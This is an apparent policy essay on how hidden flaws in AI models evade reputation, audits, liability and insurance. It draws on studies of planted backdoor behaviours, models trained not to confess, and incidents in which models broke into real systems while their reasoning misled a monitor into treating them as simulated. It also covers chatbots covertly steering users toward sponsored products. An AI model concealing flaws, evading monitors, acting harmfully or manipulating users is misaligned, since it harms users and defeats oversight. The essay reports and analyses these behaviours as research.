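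The right tool made a large difference for some behaviours. One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the models. When a tool made them write the user's messages instead, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confessing. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Averaged across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on these models.

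Ten guesses per run is generous, because a regulator who received ten accusations, at least nine of them false, would not know which to believe. A model's own answers can also point to a flaw that does not exist. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that a model with nothing planted in it often invented a goal, such as maximising user engagement, when pressed to name one.

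A clean audit would give limited reassurance at these detection rates, even if the auditor never raised a false alarm. If one model in ten has a serious flaw and the auditor finds 35.5% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 6.7%. With the best tool, which finds 58%, the chance falls to about 4.5%.

### What a planted flaw shows about an unplanned one

Researchers can plant flaws in a model and count how many an auditor misses. If the auditor misses many, its failure to find an unplanned flaw is weak evidence that none exists. It is less safe to infer that an auditor who finds planted flaws will also find real ones.

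Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour changes only a small and recognisable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a flaw that emerged from the whole of training. Their auditor also knew there was something to find. But the auditor had no special training for this work, a stronger model might do better, and a model may not have been trained to conceal an unplanned flaw.

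Some methods do find unplanned flaws. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search of six models with public weights and found over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour, some in only 1% of responses. One model replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and the researchers do not yet know why. They also cannot say how many patterns they missed, because nobody has a list of a model's real flaws to check against.

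In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried a test based on how quickly a model learns. They trained a model on examples of a bad behaviour but let the training change only a small, random share of the numbers it would normally adjust. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour with less training than one that does not.

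One of the models from *WeirdChat* sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. Kane and colleagues' ordinary test prompts did not reveal this. When training could change only 5% of the usual numbers, the model reached 64% of the score it reached with full training. For two behaviours that the earlier search had failed to find, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, but must guess what the behaviour is and have either access to the weights or a way to train the model. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the test gives a wrong answer.

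The break-ins show that a developer's own audits can miss serious flaws. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that its models had flaws this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its first search for incidents, which covered about 141,000 records, missed the fourth break-in, so it widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident even if it had been running, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

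### Flaws the maker does not know about

Asbestos and tobacco executives left memos showing they knew their products were dangerous. An AI developer may have no such memo because it does not know about the flaw. Mythos 5's reasoning was biased: it tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing its task. Anthropic looked through the model's training for the origin of this bias and found no single cause.

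A developer cannot fix a flaw it has not noticed, so the threat of losing customers can only encourage it to search for such flaws. But a search that finds a flaw also produces a record that lawyers and journalists can use. A developer that worries more about the record than about the flaw may prefer to search less.

Companies often know about a harm without knowing its full extent. Anthropic had described milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier system cards but had not realised how serious the consequences could be. Similarly, Johns-Manville knew about asbestosis in the 1930s but had not realised that asbestos could also cause cancer.

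A developer can sometimes reduce a flaw without understanding it, just as doctors could tell people to stop smoking before anyone knew how smoke caused cancer. Biased reasoning has generally decreased in Anthropic's newer models, and the company has some evidence that changes in how it trains them are responsible.

### The same flaw in every copy

Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one test. Copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to go wrong in the same way, whereas four human contractors might have made four different mistakes.

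If a thousand human advisers each have an independent 1% chance of holding a dangerous misconception, about ten will hold it, and a client who asks a second adviser will usually discover the error. If a thousand copies of one model replace them, and the model has a 1% chance of having the misconception, there is a 99% chance that no copy has it and a 1% chance that every copy does. The average is still ten, but if every copy has the misconception, a second opinion from the same model will not reveal the error.

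A flaw is also harder to detect when most people are exposed to it. Doll could compare smokers with non-smokers, but if nearly everyone in a profession relies on the same model, researchers have few non-users to compare them with.

Switching to a newer version or another company's product may not help either. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a public list, records that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. That quirk was harmless, but a harmful one could persist the same way. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that developers may inherit the faults of the models they build on.

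Copies of a model are identical, so showing that one has a flaw shows that they all do. The developer can then replace every copy it controls, whereas asbestos has to be removed one building at a time. Models with public weights are harder to recall, because anyone who downloaded the weights can keep using them.

### Harm that comes all at once

Asbestos and Vioxx harmed people one by one, so researchers could eventually count enough cases to detect the harm. Some people fear that AI will cause a different kind of harm, for example by helping someone release a dangerous virus or by disabling a power grid. One such event could do most of the damage before anyone had a second case to compare it with.

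Suppose a flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing such a disaster. A model with the flaw has a 99% chance of going ten years without one, and a model without the flaw is certain to do so. Ten years without a disaster therefore provide almost no evidence about which of the two is in use. Ruling out a risk of that size from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 years without a disaster.

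Reputation gives the maker little reason to prevent such an event, even if everyone would immediately blame the right firm and stop buying from it. At a discount rate of 10%, a firm's future honest profit is worth ten times its yearly profit. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing all of it therefore costs the firm, on average, 1% of its yearly profit. A purely self-interested firm would refuse any precaution that cost more than that. The number of people who would die does not change this limit, because the firm cannot lose more customers than it has.

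Smaller incidents can give warning of a large one, and investigators can replay them. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Investigators can run such a simulation a thousand times to estimate how often a model acts harmfully, which they cannot do from a single real event. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so they may behave differently in a real emergency.

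### What happens when only visible repairs pay

A developer has limited staff and computing time, and work on one fault takes time from another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem for employees who have several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. Its example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure.

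A hypothetical team repairs both visible and hidden faults in a chatbot. An hour on visible faults prevents $100 of harm and an hour on hidden faults prevents $300, but the team runs out of useful leads on hidden faults after 20 hours a week. On a fixed salary, the team is content to work 40 hours a week and divide them as its manager asks. If it gets a bonus for each visible fault it repairs, it works 60 hours, all on visible faults, because work on hidden faults is just as tiring and earns no bonus.

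| Pay | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Harm prevented per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 hours | 20 hours | $8,000 |
| Bonus for visible repairs | 60 hours | None | $6,000 |

The team works half as many hours again and prevents a quarter less harm. The general rule in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is that a bonus for the measured task is worth paying only if

*b*₁ > *d* × *b*₂

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *d* is the number of hours of unmeasured work that the employee drops for each extra hour of measured work. In the example, the team adds 40 visible hours and drops 20 hidden ones, so *d* is 0.5. The bonus fails because $100 is less than half of $300.

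Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure one task perfectly. They use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time. A builder in a hurry may neglect details that the owner cares about more than speed but cannot easily measure.

Reputation works like the bonus in the example, but an employer can replace a bonus with a fixed wage, while the public cannot agree to stop reacting to the faults it sees. A developer can still protect its own staff from this pressure. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. For a developer, that would mean a separate team for hidden faults, whose pay and time do not depend on complaints or sales.

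### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient usually knows more than is in the records. A surgeon could therefore lower their published death rate by turning away patients who were sicker than their records suggested.

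*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. Relative to other states, the average severity of illness fell by about 2% to 5% among bypass patients, but did not fall among all patients admitted with heart attacks, whom hospitals cannot easily choose. Heart attack patients in the two states became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but the extra operations all went to the healthier ones.

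The healthier patients gained no significant benefit from the extra surgery. Among patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points. Hospital costs also rose. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the scores did more harm than good, at least in the short run. According to a University of Bristol summary of the version published in 2003, hospitals gave severely ill patients treatments that were less effective and that the scores did not cover.

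In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of surgeons said the scores had led them to accept only healthier patients for bypass surgery. Earlier studies of New York had reported dramatic improvements in care, but they looked only at patients who had the operation. Average outcomes in that group improve when surgeons turn away the sickest patients, even if no surgeon gets any better.

A chatbot developer can improve a published error rate in a similar way, by training its model to decline the hardest questions. Training can also make a fault harder to see without removing it. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess to planted behaviours, though this also reinforced those behaviours.

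### Whether repairing visible faults helps with hidden ones

The opposing view is that visible and hidden faults often have the same cause, so pressure to fix one also reduces the other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding the measured task helps both tasks if work on it makes the unmeasured one easier. In the repair team example, the bonus becomes worthwhile if each hour on visible faults also prevents more than $50 of hidden harm, a sixth of what an hour spent directly on hidden faults prevents.

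The surgeons' scores had some effects of this kind. Dranove and colleagues found that patients were better matched to hospitals because of the scores, with teaching hospitals treating more of the sickest. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reports that a later study by Chen and Meinecke found both patient selection and better quality when scores were public.

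Complaints can also lead a developer to faults that users have not noticed. OpenAI had AI judges review millions of conversations and found that those in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. People seemed unable to notice some of the faults in those conversations. This method will work less well for slanted advice that leaves users content.

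Some evidence suggests that a repair can reach beyond the cases used in training. When Anthropic added more training in good conduct, biased reasoning decreased on a test kept separate from that training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports early success in using AI agents to correct faults in models. The paper warns that the tests only approximate real behaviour, and that the company did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

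It matters whether training changes the cause of a fault or only the behaviour that people noticed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. More practice on the same levels would have improved its score without correcting the mistake. A developer can expose such a mistake by moving the coin or, in a chatbot, by testing for faults that the training did not target.

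## Replacing reputation: liability, insurance, disclosure and audits

A developer that would lose no customers over a hidden flaw may still fix it if courts make it pay for the harm or insurers charge more to cover it. Labels and audits work through customers, by telling them what they cannot see for themselves. All of these depend on somebody finding the flaw, but fewer people have to find it than when reputation works alone, because one injured user can sue, while customers punish a firm only if many of them know and care.

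### What a lawsuit has to cost

Liability did far more than reputation in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, but sellers there could not escape it. Real victims have to notice the harm, connect it with the product, sue in time and win. If a flaw earns the firm *g* a year and does harm worth *H*, and victims recover a share *c* of their losses, the firm gains by removing the flaw only if

*cH* > *g*

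Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw earns a firm $5 million a year and costs its users $20 million. If victims are compensated for only a tenth of their losses, the firm pays $2 million and still profits from keeping the flaw. To make the flaw unprofitable, courts would have to award more than 2.5 times each loss they compensate. If the firm pays ten years later and discounts at 10%, the multiple rises to about 6.5.

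Lawsuits can also raise *c* over time, because they bring out evidence that later victims can use, as they did with asbestos and tobacco.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive covers software supplied as an online service, and that victims need not show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

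The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which left products launched on that day under neither the new directive nor the old one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Each country has to pass its own law to implement the directive. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany published its act in October.

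Several of the rules address difficulties that victims of a hidden flaw would face.

| Difficulty for the victim | What the directive provides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The developer holds the evidence | A court can order the developer to disclose it | The claim must already be plausible, and the court must consider trade secrets |
| The defect is hard to prove | The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds evidence, the product breaks a relevant safety rule, or it obviously malfunctioned | The developer can rebut the presumption |
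| The cause is hard to prove | The court presumes the link if the harm is typical of a proven defect | The same |
| The technology is too complex for the victim to prove her case | The court presumes the defect, the link or both | She must show that what the court presumes is likely |
| The injury appears late | The right to compensation lasts 25 years instead of 10 | The clock starts when the product goes on the market |

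The German act goes further on evidence. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), a court can make the defendant compile documents from information it already has and can order third parties to disclose evidence. Someone who sues the maker of a tutoring app could therefore seek records from the company whose model the app uses. But third parties can withhold trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect if they refuse to disclose evidence.

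At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, Germany's consumer federation asked for a right to see evidence before suing. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that the law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for one. He argued that a firm that expects a court order has a reason to show its evidence early, to discourage a hopeless lawsuit. Early disclosure may help someone who already suspects the product, but a user with no grounds for suspicion will not ask for the evidence.

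The directive also does not cover much of the harm a hidden disposition could cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover money lost through an AI agent, and that JPMorgan has clients bear such losses from its own agent. Even with good evidence, a victim of bad financial advice would have to rely on national law.

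The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new rules. Centre-right members answered that the EU's AI Act was enough.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer that never looked for a flaw therefore cannot use this defence if known methods would have found it. It is less clear how a court would treat methods that find a planted flaw in a third or a half of attempts, as Sheshadri and colleagues' did. The directive lets countries keep existing laws that rule out this defence, and also lets them rule it out for particular kinds of product.

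The 25-year limit would have barred many asbestos claims, because mesothelioma usually takes 20 to 40 years to appear. Few AI harms are likely to take that long. Victims must also sue within three years, but that period starts only when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

### Whether a chatbot is a product in American law

In the United States, product liability generally covers products but not services, so courts first have to decide which a chatbot is.

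Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Loughran and Jones explain in *Artificial intelligence on trial* that the court let the product claims proceed because they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age verification, rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The court also found that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the app's underlying language model was built at Google and made the app defective.

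Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) say it agreed the app was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. The case settled before the plaintiff had to prove them.

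The distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to a hidden disposition. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A tendency to discourage people from seeking help comes from training, which also looks like design, but it reaches the user only as words. A developer could argue that the user is complaining about what the chatbot said.

Twelve California cases against OpenAI are proceeding together. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, partly because of a "sycophantic design". OpenAI described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", and as of May 2026 the court had not decided whether it was a product. The order that joined the cases, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), deals only with procedure.

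Plaintiffs can also sue for negligence, which does not require them to show that a product caused the harm. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed a young user, although the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to social media. The judge upheld the verdict in June. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused harm, regardless of what content the user had seen. Meta expects to win on appeal.

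Negligence liability is a weaker threat to a developer that does not know about its model's flaw, because the victim has to show that a careful developer would have found it. In all these cases, a user or family had already noticed the harm and blamed a particular product, so the cases do not show how a court would treat a flaw that users cannot recognise.

### Proving a hidden disposition in court

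Imagine a chatbot that tends to talk people out of seeing a doctor. Normally 10% of people with a certain symptom delay treatment for too long, but 15% of the chatbot's users do. The risk ratio, *RR*, is 1.5. If the chatbot never prevents a delay, the share of its users' delays that it caused is

(*RR* − 1) / *RR* = 0.5 / 1.5 = one third

Civil courts generally ask whether the product more likely than not caused the harm. With only these statistics, every user who delayed treatment would fail that test, although the chatbot harmed a third of them. Statistics alone can meet the test only if the product more than doubles the risk. In the APPROVe trial the risk ratio for Vioxx was 1.92, which gives a 48% probability that the drug caused a given patient's injury.

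Victims of an AI model may have better evidence than statistics. If the developer kept the conversation, an expert could run it a thousand times on the same model and a thousand times on a version retrained to remove the tendency. If the original model discouraged a visit to the doctor in 60% of runs and the retrained one in 5%, that would be strong evidence that the tendency produced the advice. But this test could not show whether the patient would have gone to the doctor without that advice.

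The European presumptions help the user here. If she has proved the defect and her harm is typical of it, the developer has to show that the chatbot did not cause the harm. It could try to use the same statistics to argue that two in three delays would have happened anyway.

She would still have to prove the defect. The directive sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give bad advice before it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a safer successor does not by itself prove that the old model was defective. Disclosure also covers only evidence at the developer's disposal. A court may decide that this does not include results from tests that were never run, in which case a developer that never tested for the tendency would have little to hand over.

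A user could probably prove a gross and frequent fault from her own conversation log. A consumer group or regulator with records from thousands of users would have a much better chance than she would of proving a mild one. The directive allows someone to claim on behalf of several injured people, which makes it easier to pool such evidence.

### Insurers who refuse the risk

An insurer that expects to pay for a firm's mistakes has a reason to inspect the firm's products and charge more for dangerous ones. A developer would then pay for a hidden flaw through higher annual premiums, even before any scandal. To set those premiums, the insurer needs either a record of past claims or a test it trusts.

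Existing claims are a poor guide to hidden dispositions. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings in the United States. It found that misinformation dominated the incidents and that lawsuits concentrated on intellectual property. A publisher can often recognise its own text when a developer has copied it, but the victim of a hidden disposition may never file a claim.

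Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One form excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation. Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. RAND found that other policies do not mention AI, which leaves the policyholder and insurer to argue about cover after something has gone wrong.

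Anthropic warns in its share-offering document that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to an article in the National Law Review. Companies list every serious risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic thinks such a loss is. But it suggests that insurers may be unwilling to police the worst risks for the public.

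Part of the problem is that copies of a model fail together. An insurer might cover 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of a fault in its AI system.

| | Independent faults | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | About $20 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond average claims | $10 million | $990 million |
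| Premium per business | $11,000 | $109,000 |

The premiums assume that investors want a 10% annual return for putting their capital at risk. Almost all of the premium for the shared model pays for that capital. Few businesses would buy such a policy, and a developer that made its model slightly safer would see little change in the price. RAND identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance.

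Asbestos ruined insurers in a different way, because many had sold policies that covered any injury during a given year, even if the victim claimed decades later. In *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a federal appeal court held that any insurer whose policy was in force between a worker's first exposure and the appearance of disease could have to pay. Insurers therefore faced claims under policies they had priced before they understood the danger. Today's insurers can limit this risk by covering only claims made during the policy year. AI faults also usually do harm sooner than asbestos, so insurers are more likely to suffer one very bad year than thirty years of rising claims.

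The asbestos case also shows how little a refusal to insure can achieve. American and Canadian life insurers were generally turning away asbestos workers by 1918, but asbestos consumption kept rising until 1973. The refusals hurt the workers, who had no power over the manufacturers. The new AI exclusions affect businesses that use AI, and these businesses can demand better terms from a developer or choose another one. If they read their policies, they may put more pressure on developers than asbestos workers could put on manufacturers.

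An uninsured developer can still owe damages, but it can pay only up to what it owns. Small firms can escape late claims by closing, and even a very large firm cannot fully cover a catastrophe that costs more than its assets.

### Choosing among AI systems of hidden quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested the effects of labels. They gave 330 people 30 decisions each, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They learned immediately whether each answer was correct and earned about ten cents for each correct one.

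The good systems were designed to be right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and nobody told participants how many. The systems changed after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and keep using it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. Those bad systems had done well in tests but had learned from poor data, so they failed in use. A final group of 30 saw the accuracy score and the quality of the data, which together identified the good systems with certainty.

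Participants would probably have been right about 55% of the time without help, judging by earlier studies. The table shows how often the AI systems were expected to be correct, based on their intended accuracies, and how the accuracy score affected participants' results.

| Bad systems out of ten | Picking at random | Picking any with a high score | Effect of showing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
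| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 1.2 more correct answers in ten |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 more |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | No clear effect |

With six bad systems, the score turns an AI market that is worse than a person's own judgement into one that is better. With nine, people would do best to ignore the AI systems unless they can identify the good one.

People adjusted to these differences in the right direction, but not nearly enough. In the groups that saw only names, or names and scores, they delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They overestimated how common bad systems were when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Thirty rounds of immediate feedback hardly corrected these beliefs. Users of real chatbots often get no immediate feedback about a hidden trait, so they are likely to learn even less.

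Showing people the accuracy score improved their results because they chose better systems when they delegated. It did not make them delegate more often. A label can therefore be useful even if it is incomplete and changes few people's general opinion of AI.

The group with full information delegated only 57.7% of its decisions, although one system in every set was marked as good and was right nine times out of ten. People lost an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems. They tested full information only when nine out of ten systems were bad, and seeing so many bad ones may have discouraged people from delegating. Even so, this group got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names.

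Low use of good systems matters for developers as well as users. A firm that pays to remove a hidden flaw, and can prove the flaw is gone, may still win few customers.

The experiment provides little evidence about how firms would respond to labels, because the researchers fixed the quality and price of every system. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that prominent hygiene grades made restaurant kitchens cleaner and drew customers to the cleaner restaurants. But a dirty kitchen is easier for an inspector to see than a hidden flaw in an AI system. The experiment's labels were also true because the researchers wrote them, whereas a developer can choose which benchmark results to publish.

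### When a certificate does not pay

If a developer's own claims are not credible, it can pay someone else to confirm them. Zhang and colleagues model this in a 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed. Two firms each choose between a low-quality model and a high-quality one, which makes fewer serious errors but is slower and more expensive to run. A firm that chooses the high-quality model can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it.

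The economic model has a "quality trap", in which both firms offer the low-quality model although society would be better off if one offered the better model. A simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. The better model's reliability is worth $10 a year to each of 10 million users. Its slowness costs each user $3, running it costs the firm an extra $2 per user, and the certificate costs $10 million a year. If everyone used the better model, the gain would be $5 per user, or $50 million in total, which leaves $40 million after paying for the certificate.

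Only buyers who understand the certificate will pay extra for the better model, so the firm can earn at most $5 from each of them.

| Users who understand the certificate | Most the firm can earn from them | Profit after paying for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | −$5 million |
| 20% | $10 million | Nothing |
| 50% | $25 million | $15 million |

Below 20%, no firm will pay for the certificate, even though it is perfectly accurate. A cheaper certificate would help, as would a simpler one that more people understood.

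Zhang and colleagues compare several policies and find that they work in different ways. A standard certificate increases the share of users who can reward quality. A minimum standard bans the worst models directly, but it gives firms no reason to exceed it and may rule out a cheap model that suits some users. Liability makes errors more expensive for the firm, so it can work even if no customer understands the certificate. In their model, liability never makes the trap larger and may shrink it.

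Zhang and colleagues assume that certificates are truthful, but real certifiers may have reasons to approve a bad product, particularly if the firm they are judging pays them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to commission yearly pollution audits from private firms that they chose and paid themselves, so a strict auditor risked losing the contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different arrangement with 473 plants over two years.

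About half of the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to some firms being more honest than others.

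The plants with independent auditors also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly from the plants that had polluted most. Better reports gave the regulator information it could act on. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Assigning auditors at random might have achieved less if nobody had checked their work.

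Developers have promised outside scrutiny that resembles parts of the Gujarat reform. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could see far more than Apollo Research did in its three days with GPT-6 Astra. But they would depend on the company for access, so they could have the same reason to soften their findings as Gujarat's old auditors, even if someone else paid them.

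Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could therefore replace the auditor or leave the accord without breaking the law. Gujarat's plants had no such choice, because the audits were compulsory and a regulator could fine or close a plant that polluted too much.

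Illinois has gone beyond promises by passing an AI audit law. Requiring audits would not be enough to make them honest, since Gujarat's audits were compulsory and auditors still missed most violations. The Gujarat trial suggests looking at who selects the auditor, who pays, whether anyone repeats the tests, and what happens to an auditor whose report is wrong.

| Feature | Gujarat reform | Embedded evaluators | White House accord |
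|---|---|---|---|
| Can the audited firm opt out? | No | Yes, as a voluntary promise | Yes |
| What protects a critical auditor? | Random assignment and a central fund | The company's willingness to keep its promise | No legal guarantee |
| What keeps the auditor accurate? | Repeat measurements, then bonuses for accuracy | Depends on the terms each company agrees | Depends on the terms each company agrees |

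Under an AI version of the Gujarat reform, every large developer could pay a fee to fund auditors assigned by a public body, and a second team would repeat a random sample of the tests. Because there are so few developers and people able to audit them, assignment could not be as random as it was among hundreds of plants. Auditors might also hope to work for a developer later, which would give them a reason to be lenient no matter who paid them now.

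Repeating a test is also less informative for AI than for pollution. A chimney emits the same smoke whoever measures it, although its owner may clean up before a visit. A model that recognises tests could behave well for both teams, and their matching results would make a false finding look reliable. Auditors would need to draw tests from records of real use, as OpenAI did in its simulation with Astra, and have the legal right to obtain those records.

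Auditors would also need a limit to test against. Gujarat's rules limited how much pollution a plant could emit, so an auditor's report was either right or wrong. There is no comparable limit on how often a chatbot may flatter its users or discourage them from seeing a doctor. Until a regulator or court sets one, an honest auditor can report the rate, but the developer can still call it acceptable.

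## A worked case: an assistant whose recommendations are quietly slanted

An assistant could slant its recommendations to benefit its maker, for example by favouring a hotel chain that pays the maker a commission, or by playing down bad news about the maker. The commission is hypothetical, but researchers have tested how slanted answers affect users and measured how some models describe the companies that made them.

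### Whether users notice, and whether it changes their choices

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, while others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

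Afterwards, participants who had noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows the average share of those books that were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
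| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people made a large difference to how often they picked one, while listing the sponsored books first made little. The warning and labels lowered the share of people who picked a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A chatbot that hid its purpose persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6% of them reported any bias.

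The chatbots seldom invented facts, so a user who checked every statement in a slanted answer might find nothing false. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics separately, so they cannot be sure which ones changed people's minds.

The experiment covered one cheap product and a single session, and the models were following the researchers' instructions. It shows what a slanted assistant could do, but it doesn't establish how any company's assistant behaves.

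Hidden advertising can even make a chatbot look better. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) put personalised ads into a chatbot's answers in an experiment with 179 people. Participants found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the chatbot disclosed its ads, 49% of participants still noticed none. People who learned about the ads found them manipulative and trusted the chatbot less.

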